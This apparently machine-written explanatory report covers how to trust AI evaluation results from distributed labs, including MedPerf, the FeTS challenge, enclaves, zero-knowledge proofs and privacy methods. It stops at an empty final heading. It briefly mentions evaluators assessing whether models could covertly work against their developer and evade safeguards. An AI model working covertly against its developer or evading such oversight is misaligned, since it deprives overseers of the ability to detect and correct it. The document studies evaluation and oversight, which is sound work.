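# Trusting results from a distributed network of independent AI evaluation labs

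## Why AI testing is spread across labs, and how a result can mislead

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out how well they work and how they fail. A model's developer usually tests it first. Separate organisations, called evaluation labs, may then test it again, often on data that nobody else can see. Labs that test the same model in this way form a distributed network, and anyone who relies on the network has to decide how much to trust each result.

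Suppose a group of hospitals is considering buying a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The developer says the model scored 92%. Before the hospitals can use that number, they need to know who measured it, on whose patients, and how many other labs the developer tried first. They can't find out by looking at the X-rays used in the test, because those belong to another hospital's patients.

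### Why no single lab does all the testing

The most obvious obstacle is privacy law, which in both the United States and the European Union restricts how a hospital may share records that identify patients. Removing the names doesn't always help, since a rare diagnosis together with an age and a postcode may identify someone. The usual solution is federated evaluation, which the medical testing platform MedPerf uses. Each hospital receives the model, runs it on private test data, and sends back only the results.

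Even without privacy law, one hospital's patients could not represent patients everywhere. Suppose the X-ray model gets 96% of clear-cut cases right and 76% of difficult ones. It will score 92% at a community hospital where four cases in five are clear-cut, but 86% at a referral hospital where half are difficult. This variation is one reason for proposals such as *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), a plan for US labs that would report on health models across populations and sites. Language creates a similar need outside medicine. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. They also translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, which an institute without Kiswahili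 speakers would have struggled to do well.

Expertise is also scarce, and no single organisation has all of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most governments can build and keep enough of it in-house, and suggest that auditors who lack a specialism subcontract or form consortia. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models, with the work divided by specialism. Mowshowitz (2026) describes their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would catch it. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside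 the models. Averaging Apollo's findings with Goodfire's would be meaningless because they study different things, whereas a network split by population, such as ten hospitals running the same test, produces scores that can sensibly be combined.

Test items also lose their value once they leak. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they were meant to measure, a problem known as benchmark contamination. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the choice that outside testing used to require. Either the evaluator handed over its test prompts, which the developer might then see in advance, or the developer handed over its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and risked losing its intellectual property. Their employer, Google DeepMind, has begun a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety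 Institute and others in which the developer can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights. Spreading the items across labs also helps, because a leak at one lab doesn't expose the other labs' tests.

The secrecy that protects a hospital's patients and test items also keeps outsiders from noticing if the hospital has mislabelled a tenth of its X-rays.

### What each party knows and wants

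The developer knows the model best and has seen every result that labs sent back to it, including those it never published. It wants a good score and wants to keep the model's weights secret. Brundage and colleagues found that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can have considerable influence over its timing, its scope and what gets published.

A site is a place, such as a hospital, that holds test data and runs the test. Its staff know their patients and how they actually ran the test, including any shortcuts. They usually don't know what other sites found. A hospital that may buy the model has good reason to want an accurate answer, though it may not want to spend much staff time getting one.

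Some sites are evaluation labs that make their living from testing. Such a lab wants a reputation for accuracy, which encourages honest reporting, but it probably also wants the developer to invite it back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an invented evaluator who fears he will lose both future work and a job offer from the company under test unless his report is glowing. This is a thought experiment and doesn't show that any real lab has softened a report, but Brundage and colleagues note that real evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Ties can be even closer. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

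The coordinator sends the developer's model to the sites, sets the protocol and collects the results. It sees every score the sites report but none of the cases behind them. It wants comparable results, but it also needs sites to keep taking part, so it can't make the protocol as demanding as a statistician might like.

Adan and colleagues reviewed the documented roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on agents, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. A joint report that lists many institutes may therefore rest on measurements made by only a few, and readers who count each listed institute as an independent confirmation will trust the result too much.

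### How much of a score is chance

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right, so 368 correct answers out of 400 is 92%. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is. If only 8% of patients have pneumonia, a program that labels everyone healthy also scores 92%, but it misses every case of pneumonia.

Another 400 patients from the same hospital would give a slightly different figure. The standard error describes how much such figures typically vary from one sample to the next. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual estimate is

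standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 400, that comes to about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 89.3% to 94.7%. If someone repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of patients, so halving its width takes four times as many, or 1,600.

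"True accuracy" here means only the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited number of patients like these, tested in the same way. Testing it on a million X-rays from the community hospital would make the interval extremely narrow, but its accuracy at the referral hospital would still be 86%.

### The parts of a reported score

A simple equation keeps the different sources of variation apart:

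**reported score = the model's average performance + population effect + lab effect + sampling error**

Average performance is what the model would score across the populations of all the sites if every site tested it in the agreed way. The population effect is the real difference between the model's performance on one site's cases and its average performance. The lab effect comes from how the lab tested the model. The lab may have excluded blurred images, or set a different threshold for calling a shadow pneumonia. Sampling error comes from which cases happened to be in the test, and it is the only one of these terms that the confidence interval above covers.

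Suppose a model's average performance is 88%. One hospital has easier cases than most, which adds 3 points to the model's score. Its staff discarded the blurred images, which adds 2, and an unlucky sample of patients subtracts 1, so the hospital reports 92%. A second hospital has harder cases, which lower the score by 4 points. It follows the test protocol, has average luck with its sample, and reports 84%. Both hospitals reported their results honestly, but if the second had bought the model because of the first's result, it would have found the model's performance 8 points lower than expected.

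Of the two middle terms, the population effect is a fact about the model, and buyers want to know its size for their own patients. The lab effect is an error that they want removed. Averaging over many sites won't necessarily remove it, because if every lab discards its blurred images, the average will still be too high by the full 2 points.

Nobody can tell how large each term is from a single result, because it shows only the sum. If two labs test the same model on the same cases, the population effect is the same for both, so a large gap between their scores must come mostly from how they tested. The equation is a simplification, and its terms won't always add up exactly. Scores can't go above 100%, and discarding blurred images may matter more at a hospital with old equipment.

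The equation describes a single lab result, but a published score may be the best of several. Choosing whichever lab or result is most favourable is called lab shopping. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time everywhere, and five labs each test it on 400 patients without any lab effect. The highest of the five scores will on average be about 91.7%, through luck alone. A developer could publish that score with a correctly calculated confidence interval, and a reader could not tell from the number that it was the best of five.

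Federated evaluation developed largely within medical AI, but most of the methods for judging its results come from three other fields. Measurement laboratories have long checked one another by testing the same items and comparing results. Organisers of multi-hospital clinical trials have ways to detect careless or invented data remotely, and to combine results that differ between sites. Research on auditors and raters has examined what happens to their judgements when the party they assess chooses and pays them. Few people have yet tried any of these methods on AI evaluation labs, so how well they would work there is partly a guess.

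### Who chooses the evaluators in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI systems as it stood in December 2025. Taking part was voluntary, and only a few developers accounted for most of the activity. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They typically worked under confidential contracts, and companies sometimes didn't name the evaluators.

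Access has since deepened in places, on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". After the company announced its four assessors in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell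 readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, which is a useful protection because readers will at least know that something is missing.

The US government has begun to press for outside auditors but leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. More than 100 people had already signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that no evaluator's pay depend on its findings. The signatories also want each company to bring in several evaluators and let them publish where their conclusions differ.

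Some members of Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of them yet law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that the government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The SAFE AI Act would instead place the government's own evaluators inside the companies.

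## Running a model on test data that stay where they are

Each site has to run the test, whoever chooses the evaluation labs. MedPerf, the platform for federated evaluation in medicine, is free software from MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how an evaluation works from start to finish.

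MedPerf splits the coordinator's job in two. A benchmark committee, which may include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, decides what to test and how. A platform provider, such as MLCommons, runs the central server. The server records where to find each program, which datasets and models are included in the test, and what results the sites have sent in. It doesn't store patient data or model code.

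### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a committee wants to test the pneumonia model at ten hospitals. It defines the task, says which patients to include and how to label their X-rays, and picks a metric such as accuracy. It then supplies three containers, which are packages that each hold a program and the other software it needs, so that it runs in much the same way on different computers. One container prepares the data, one holds a reference model for testing the setup, and one calculates the scores. The committee's choices affect the results at all ten hospitals, but it has to write the preparation program without seeing the hospitals' files.

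Each hospital then runs the preparation container on its own X-rays. The program converts them to a common format, checks for corrupt or odd files, and calculates summary statistics. Staff label each X-ray according to whether the patient has pneumonia. MedPerf also calculates a hash of the finished dataset, a short string of characters that would change if even one pixel changed. According to RANO's *Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)*, a guide for hospitals in a current brain tumour study, only the hash and the statistics leave the site at this point, and only after someone there has looked at them and clicked to confirm. The site also runs the reference model on its data and sends in the result, and the committee decides whether to admit the dataset.

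The hospital has the most freedom at this step, since it selects the patients and labels them. The coordinator never sees the X-rays, the labels or the patients the hospital left out. The hash would reveal a later change to the dataset, but it can't show whether the original labels were right.

Meanwhile the developer puts the trained model in its own container, which takes in prepared data and outputs predictions. The developer uploads the container to an online store, registers it with the server and asks to join the test. The committee approves or refuses the request after a trial run. When a hospital downloads the container, MedPerf checks it against the registered details, so the hospital should notice if somebody has swapped the model on the way. The design in *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) also denies new code any network access and restricts which files it can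 read, so that a malicious model can't send patients' X-rays back to its developer.

The developer is less protected, because the hospital has a working copy of the model on its own computer. In 2023 MLCommons was still developing technical safeguards for models and planned standard contract terms that would forbid hospitals from reverse-engineering the models.

The hospital now approves the model and runs it. The scoring container compares the predictions with the labels and writes a results file, which staff review before uploading. In the brain tumour study, the site has to submit each model's results separately and confirm each time.

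This review protects patients, because staff can check that the file contains only what it should. It also lets the hospital see the score before deciding whether to release it. If the hospital withheld a result it disliked, the coordinator would see only that the result was missing, which could equally be due to a faulty graphics card. Someone with full control of the hospital's computer could also edit the results file before uploading it. Karargyris and colleagues list proof that the software ran faithfully as a feature for future versions.

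Finally, the server gathers the results, and the committee's policy determines who may see them. Some benchmarks may let the developer decide whether other participants or the public see its model's results. That may encourage developers to take part, but it also lets them hide a bad score, so a buyer should check whether a benchmark has this rule.

### What the pilot studies tested

Karargyris and colleagues tried MedPerf in four pilot studies with academic groups. In one, models had to outline brain tumours on scans, and in another, the pancreas. Both studies used public datasets, each standing in for a separate hospital. In the third, models had to recognise the phase of surgery in private videos of operations. The fourth ran in the cloud on a public collection of chest X-rays, partly to prepare for models that outsiders can reach only over the internet.

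The pilots showed that the same software could process scans and videos and run on different kinds of computer. They were a weaker test of whether to trust the results, because most of the data were public and the participants were research partners with little reason to cheat. Participants liked the platform's versatility but complained of sparse documentation and uninformative error logs. The server also gave so little information about each dataset that administrators had to check by hand whether a model and a dataset were compatible.

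### The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge

MedPerf's largest published test is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge of 2022, which Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. One part of the competition compared ways of training a model across hospitals, and the other tested 41 finished models on scans of 2,625 patients from 32 institutions on six continents. Five of the models were new entries, and the other 36 came from a 2021 competition that had used the same training scans. The best of those 36 beat all five new entries.

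The patients had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Each model had to segment the tumour, which means marking the parts of an MRI scan that belong to it. The main metric was the Dice score, which measures how far the model's marking overlaps with an expert's:

Dice score = 2 × shared volume / (expert's volume + model's volume)

If the expert marks 10 cubic centimetres, the model marks 8, and the two areas overlap by 7.2, the score is (2 × 7.2)/(10 + 8), or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and no overlap scores 0. The organisers calculated the score for the whole tumour with the swelling around it, for the tumour core, and for the part that lights up after an injection of contrast dye.

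A Dice score can be high despite a small but serious error. A model that marks a 10 cubic centimetre tumour perfectly but misses a second one of 0.2 cubic centimetres elsewhere in the brain still scores 0.99. The challenge therefore also used the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the two outlines are. The organisers took the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the largest, to limit the effect of a few stray points.

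On average the models did well. At most sites the top-ranked model's median Dice score was above 0.9, while two experts who outline the same tumour typically reach about 0.83 with each other. This doesn't show that the model outlines tumours better than experts do, because staff at the participating hospitals made their outlines by correcting suggestions from a group of earlier models. One of those earlier models used a framework called nnU-Net. The top-ranked model used it too, so some of its agreement with the experts may come from its similarity to the software that drafted their outlines.

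Scores were clearly lower at several sites, most often for the tumour core and the part that lights up on the scan. Zenk and colleagues call the falls in the average score moderate, but the models failed badly on some patients' scans, including at hospitals that had supplied training data. The leading models scored about the same at any given hospital, but each model's scores varied far more between hospitals. A hospital choosing among them would probably learn more from testing one on its own patients than from studying the ranking.

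Later work suggests that the gaps can be much larger. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that a model in the FeTS initiative reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. Mitchell doesn't say how many scans either figure was based on or what counted as accurate, so the example shows that a large gap can occur but not how common it is.

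The organisers looked at low-scoring scans and found a few common mistakes. Models mistook bright patches from other diseases for swelling around the tumour. They missed small spots of tumour separate from the main one. They also marked seemingly random areas as dead tissue. But the organisers could look only at scans they held centrally. For the scans that stayed in hospitals, they had a score for each patient and very little else, so they could see that a model had failed but usually not why.

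### Getting the software to run

Installing the software at every site took several weeks, even though the organisers had rehearsed with a small group of hospitals and collected the common problems in advance. Hospitals had different computers and rules. Some IT departments didn't allow Docker, the most common container system, so the organisers converted every entry to another format. When something failed, hospital staff sent log files, and the organisers tried to work out the cause by email or video call. Computing time was a smaller problem. All 41 models together needed about 86 hours to process 100 patients on one graphics processor.

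Five institutions never managed to run all the models, mostly because older entries didn't work with their graphics processors. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking because too many results were missing. New entries built on the organisers' recommended software base ran everywhere, which suggests that a network should require a common base from the start.

The process has since become easier. In the current brain tumour study, hospital staff operate MedPerf through a web page. MLCommons reports that seven sites in North America and Europe used it to test a model on 1,568 brain scans. The study's lead investigator, Evan Calabrese, said they could work across time zones without live support or significant delays. But the process is still slow, and according to RANO's guide, a site with 100 scans should expect the compatibility test to take about 10 hours and the remaining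 models another 33.

### Differences in labels and preparation

After the challenge, some institutions were able to share their test scans, and one of the organisers checked those of 1,201 patients from 16 institutions. For 125 patients (10.4%), the expert's outline or the scan itself had a major error. Some outlines were empty, and some scans appeared twice. In 43 cases someone had marked blood as tumour, probably because both look bright after the dye. Experts had checked the labels in an earlier study but missed these errors. The organisers could not access the scans of more than 1,400 other patients, and nobody knows how many of those have similar errors.

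Suppose a hospital has mislabelled a random tenth of its X-rays, and the pneumonia model is actually right 92% of the time. The model is scored as correct when it is right about a correctly labelled X-ray (0.92 × 0.9 = 82.8%) and when its mistake matches a wrong label (0.08 × 0.1 = 0.8%). Its reported accuracy is therefore 83.6%, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. To the coordinator, this lab effect of more than 8 points looks the same as a population effect from a hospital whose patients are harder to diagnose.

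Labelling errors aren't always random, though. When Zenk and colleagues removed the faulty cases, the FeTS results didn't change significantly. They suggest this may be because the training data contained some of the same mistakes, such as blood marked as tumour. A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes gets credit for repeating them, so it can look better than it is.

Labels also differ because different people make them. For the earlier competition's scans, one of two senior neuroradiologists had to approve every outline, but the hospitals that joined through FeTS relied on their own experts. The current brain tumour study has the same problem, and MLCommons says the experts' different levels of experience lead to uneven quality. It is considering measuring each expert's skill, checking outlines with an existing model, or having a central pool of experts label every hospital's scans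 remotely. A central pool would probably give the most consistent labels, but hospitals would have to let outsiders view their patients' scans.

Checking outlines with a model takes less work, and a hospital can do it without showing anyone its scans. Zenk and colleagues sorted the test scans by how well the winning model of 2021 agreed with the expert. The fifth with the least agreement contained 54.4% of the scans with major errors. Reviewing only that fifth would save a lot of time but miss nearly half of the scans with major errors. The fifth would also include scans that the expert had labelled correctly and the model had got wrong, so a hospital that deleted all of it would remove real failures of the model and raise its score.

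Programs that prepare the data can also cause trouble. MLCommons (2026) reports that its committees used to send each hospital a single container that did all the preparation. It often failed because the hospital's files weren't of the expected type or staff had misunderstood the instructions, and after an error staff couldn't easily resume where they had stopped. MLCommons has now divided the work into steps that staff can restart individually. The software regularly reports each site's progress to the server, so the committee can offer help before anyone asks.

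Wrong output from a program that finishes normally is worse than an error that stops the program, because the latter gets somebody's attention. For FeTS, the preparation software aligned each patient's scans with a standard map of the brain, and then a model removed the skull from the image. If it also removed part of the tumour, the resulting file would still be valid, and the tested model would be marked down for failing to find tissue that it never received. The organisers found errors in alignment and skull removal when they looked through the shared scans. The new preparation software pauses until someone at the hospital has reviewed the tumour outlines, and a careful reviewer should catch some of these errors.

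### When the data must travel to the model

All of this assumes that the developer is willing to send out the model. Many developers of large language models aren't, and outsiders can reach these models only through an API, an interface that accepts questions over the internet and returns the model's answers. Karargyris and colleagues plan for such models too. The hospital would still prepare the data and calculate the scores itself, but instead of the model, the container would hold a small program that sends each case to the developer's server and collects the reply.

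That small change removes much of the original protection. Patients' records now leave the hospital, so it needs a service that guarantees compliance with privacy law. Karargyris and colleagues point out that some commercial services already do this. The container also needs the network access that the 2021 design denied to new code. And its hash now identifies only the program that forwards the cases. If the developer updated the model after five of the ten hospitals had finished, the hash would stay the same, and the coordinator might unknowingly compare results from two models.

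The developer also receives the test cases, though not the labels, and could save them for training. According to Isaac and colleagues, evaluators have long relied on contracts and on developers' agreements not to log their prompts. A hospital can do little to check whether a developer keeps such a promise. Secure hardware that hides the data from the developer and the model from the hospital could solve part of the problem. MedPerf has been able to run on such hardware in Google's cloud since August 2026.

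Outside medicine, testing of this kind is only beginning. The Google DeepMind pilot described earlier tested a Gemini Flash Lite model, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute as the sources of the unpublished prompts. As in federated evaluation, each side kept its secrets, but the prompts were sent to a secure machine in Google's cloud. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to do research with OpenMined on testing with confidential data, models or benchmarks, as NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Neither project involves nearly as many institutions as the 32 in FeTS, so most of what is known about running such a test at many sites still comes from testing models on brain scans.

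## Proving what was tested and limiting what results reveal

A buyer who reads that the pneumonia model scored 92% at another hospital still has to take that result on trust. The developer may have sent the hospital a better model than the one it sells, or someone may have edited the results file. Cryptography can rule out much of this, but a hospital that publishes more information to make its score checkable may also reveal more about its patients and test cases.

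### Fixing the model and the data in advance

The simplest tool is the hash, the short string MedPerf calculates for each finished dataset. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find a second file that gives the same string. If the developer publishes the hash of its model before the test, a hospital that later buys the model can hash its own copy and compare the two strings to check that the files are identical.

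A plain hash doesn't hide short data well. If a hospital published the hash of one patient's diagnosis, anyone could hash the words "pneumonia" and "healthy" and see which matched. To prevent this, the hospital can attach a long random number to the diagnosis before hashing it, and keep the number secret. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. The hospital can't change the diagnosis afterwards without being caught, and outsiders can't learn it until the hospital releases the number. If the hospital commits to 400 cases separately, it can later reveal ten to an auditor and keep the other 390 secret.

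The developer should commit to more than the model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company that sells access to a language model could save money without its customers noticing. Swapping in a smaller model would change the weights and their hash, but shortening the hidden instructions or allowing less reasoning would not. Similarly, the threshold at which the X-ray model reports pneumonia could be changed without changing its weights.

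A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that anyone ran it. The hospital could register the right model and X-rays and then report any score it liked.

### Running the test in a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that exists only while the enclave is running. Attestation is signed evidence of which software is running inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps, which would apply to the X-ray model as follows.

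At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When someone starts an enclave, the system hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

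The hospital and the developer each send the enclave a random number. Each gets back a signed report containing the measurements, the random number it sent and a new public key for encrypting files to this enclave. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an earlier one. Each party checks the signature, compares the measurements with the ones it expects, and sends nothing if anything differs. It can get the expected measurements by building the software from published source code, or by asking someone it trusts to do so.

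If everything matches, the hospital sends its encrypted X-rays and labels, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a signed statement also ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data, and goes into a public log. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the log. They can then be confident that they are using the tested model without receiving a copy of it.

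### What enclaves cost, and who still has to be trusted

Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves ran in Amazon's cloud on ordinary processors with limited memory, so they had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each. Producing 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics processor without an enclave. Their headline figure of 21.7 times matches a comparison with ordinary processors without an enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly, and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The signed score therefore wouldn't describe the uncompressed model, and a customer who compared the hashes would notice that the two models differed.

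Enclaves that include a graphics processor have removed most of this overhead, which Trask and colleagues put at less than 5%. MedPerf now uses these enclaves for brain tumour research. Mitchell reports that it runs in Google Cloud's Confidential Space on machines with Nvidia H100 graphics processors, and that patient data become available only after the system has proved that approved code is running. Hospitals no longer get a working copy of the model, which protects the developer much better. But the scans have to leave the hospital in encrypted form, and some hospitals may not allow that.

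An enclave protects its users only as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them. In Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system's measurements, because each build uses private signing keys. They also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and AVERI, the non-profit that encrypted the prompts and judged the answers, accepted the arrangement. The pilot makes an accidental leak of the prompts much less likely, but an evaluator who distrusted Google would still have to rely on the company.

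Chips can also have flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves and suggest running the same test on different manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This would make a score harder to fake, but it would also weaken secrecy, because a break in any one enclave would expose the model and the data.

### Proving a score with mathematics

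A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince anyone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and it doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer. For the X-ray model, the developer might prove that a model with a certain hash gets 368 of 400 registered images right.

The developer's software turns every step of the calculation into equations and commits to all the intermediate values. It then has to answer questions about random combinations of the equations, which it couldn't have predicted when it committed. If even one step is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. Checking the proof takes far less work than producing it, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

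*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration on a range of models. Each proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, tiny even by 2024 standards, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds. At that rate, proving 400 one-token answers in succession would take nearly 13 days.

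Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a 4,096-token text from a 32-billion-parameter model, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proofs with Sable take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself, which is probably too slow for every reply from a popular chatbot. A benchmark is much smaller, and proving 400 texts of 4,096 tokens each would take a little over 10 hours and cost about $26.

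But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve, announced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove about 111 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. Song says its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to process the same text.

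Sable and FlashProve both prove the results of a slightly different model from the one companies usually run. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can vary with the hardware or the number of requests it is handling. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems use a version of the model rebuilt with whole numbers. Solberg found that the rebuilt 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Test scores can differ much less. The rebuilt versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Still, a proved score applies to the rebuilt version, so a buyer needs to know whether that is the version on sale.

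Song proposes checking the original model by sampling. The company commits to a record of the whole calculation, and the proof covers only randomly chosen pieces, allowing for normal rounding. At the default settings, a company could falsify just under half the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. Sampling should catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, because nearly every piece will then be wrong. It is much less suited to catching one that changes a few words in its answers, which can be enough to change the score on a multiple-choice benchmark.

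### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods start from the files that the hospital supplies, so for now a proof of this kind is, as South and colleagues put it, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the hospital's staff have mislabelled a tenth of the X-rays, the result will be a valid proof of an incorrect accuracy figure. The same is true if they left out the blurred images, picked easy cases or invented patients. The 125 FeTS cases with major errors would all have passed.

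They suggest adding separate proofs of facts about the dataset. For example, a hospital could prove that 40% of its patients were over 70 without showing anyone their records. That would help a buyer judge whether those patients resemble its own, although the proof would cover only what staff had entered in the records.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the lab ran the test only once. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off, so a lab might repeat a test and publish only the run it liked. A public log that recorded the start of every run would show which runs had no published score, but not why.

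### How a score can expose a patient

The most transparent option that South and colleagues describe is to publish the model's answer to every test case, with a proof for each. Readers can then calculate any measure they like, and may find a problem the lab never looked for, such as lower accuracy for one ethnic group. But a competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers, and a medical model's answers may reveal patients' conditions. A lab can instead publish only the overall score, with a proof, which hides the answers but prevents readers from doing their own analysis.

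Even an overall score can reveal information about one person. Suppose the hospital reports 92% on 200 X-rays, so the model got 184 right. The next day it adds one patient's X-ray and reports again. A score of 92.04% means the model got the new X-ray right (185 out of 201), and 91.54% means it got it wrong (184 out of 201). Rounding to the nearest whole percent would hide the difference here, because both scores become 92%, but it wouldn't if the two possible scores rounded to different numbers.

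Disclosing whether a model was right about a patient can reveal that patient's diagnosis. For example, a malicious developer could submit a program that labels every patient as having pneumonia. The program is right about a new patient only if that patient has pneumonia, so anyone who sees the result and knows who joined the dataset that day learns whether that person has it.

### Hiding one hospital's score

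Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the total for several hospitals without seeing any hospital's own figure. Suppose the model gets 184, 170 and 190 cases right at hospitals A, B and C. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 37, A and C choose 112, and B and C choose 58, they send:

- A: 184 + 37 + 112 = 333
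- B: 170 − 37 + 58 = 191
- C: 190 − 112 − 58 = 20

The random numbers cancel, and the coordinator gets the correct total of 544. Real systems draw these numbers from a very large range and wrap the sums around at a fixed limit, so that each message looks completely random. They also need a way to recover the total if a hospital drops out, because the remaining random numbers would no longer cancel.

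The drawback for an evaluation network is that the coordinator can no longer see which hospital had an unusual result. The hospitals could also add up their squared scores in the same way, which would show how much they differ, but not which ones to ask about it. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent the trick with the extra patient either. If only one hospital adds a patient between two reports, the change in the total still reveals that patient's result.

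### Hiding one patient's result

Differential privacy deals with the extra patient by adding random noise to what the hospital reports. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the published result. For any two datasets that differ by one person, and any set of possible reports *S*,

probability of *S* with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of *S* without the person

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Adding a patient changes the number of correct answers by at most one, so the hospital can meet this condition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. With a scale of 1, ε is 1, and no report is more than about 2.7 times as likely with the patient as without.

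Laplace noise of scale 1 has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 correct answers. On 200 cases, that is 0.7 percentage points. If the model's accuracy is 92%, the standard error from sampling is already 1.9 points, and the noise raises it only to 2.0. On 20 cases, the noise has a standard deviation of 7 points and raises the standard error from 6.1 to 9.3. The noise therefore has little effect on the precision of a hospital's overall score, but it makes scores much less precise for patients with a rare disease, who are often the ones a buyer most needs to know about.

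Hospitals can reduce the noise in the result by combining the two methods. If ten hospitals with 200 cases each use secure aggregation and add noise once, to their total, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.07 points. They would have to generate the noise jointly so that no hospital could subtract it.

Noise protects patients less each time the hospital reports. If the hospital published the same count 100 times with new noise, anyone could average the reports and reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.14 correct answers, which is enough to identify the true count. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 100 reports with ε = 1 give a total of 100, which is almost no protection. The hospital has to set a limit on the total ε in advance and stop reporting when it reaches that limit.

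### Learning the test by taking it repeatedly

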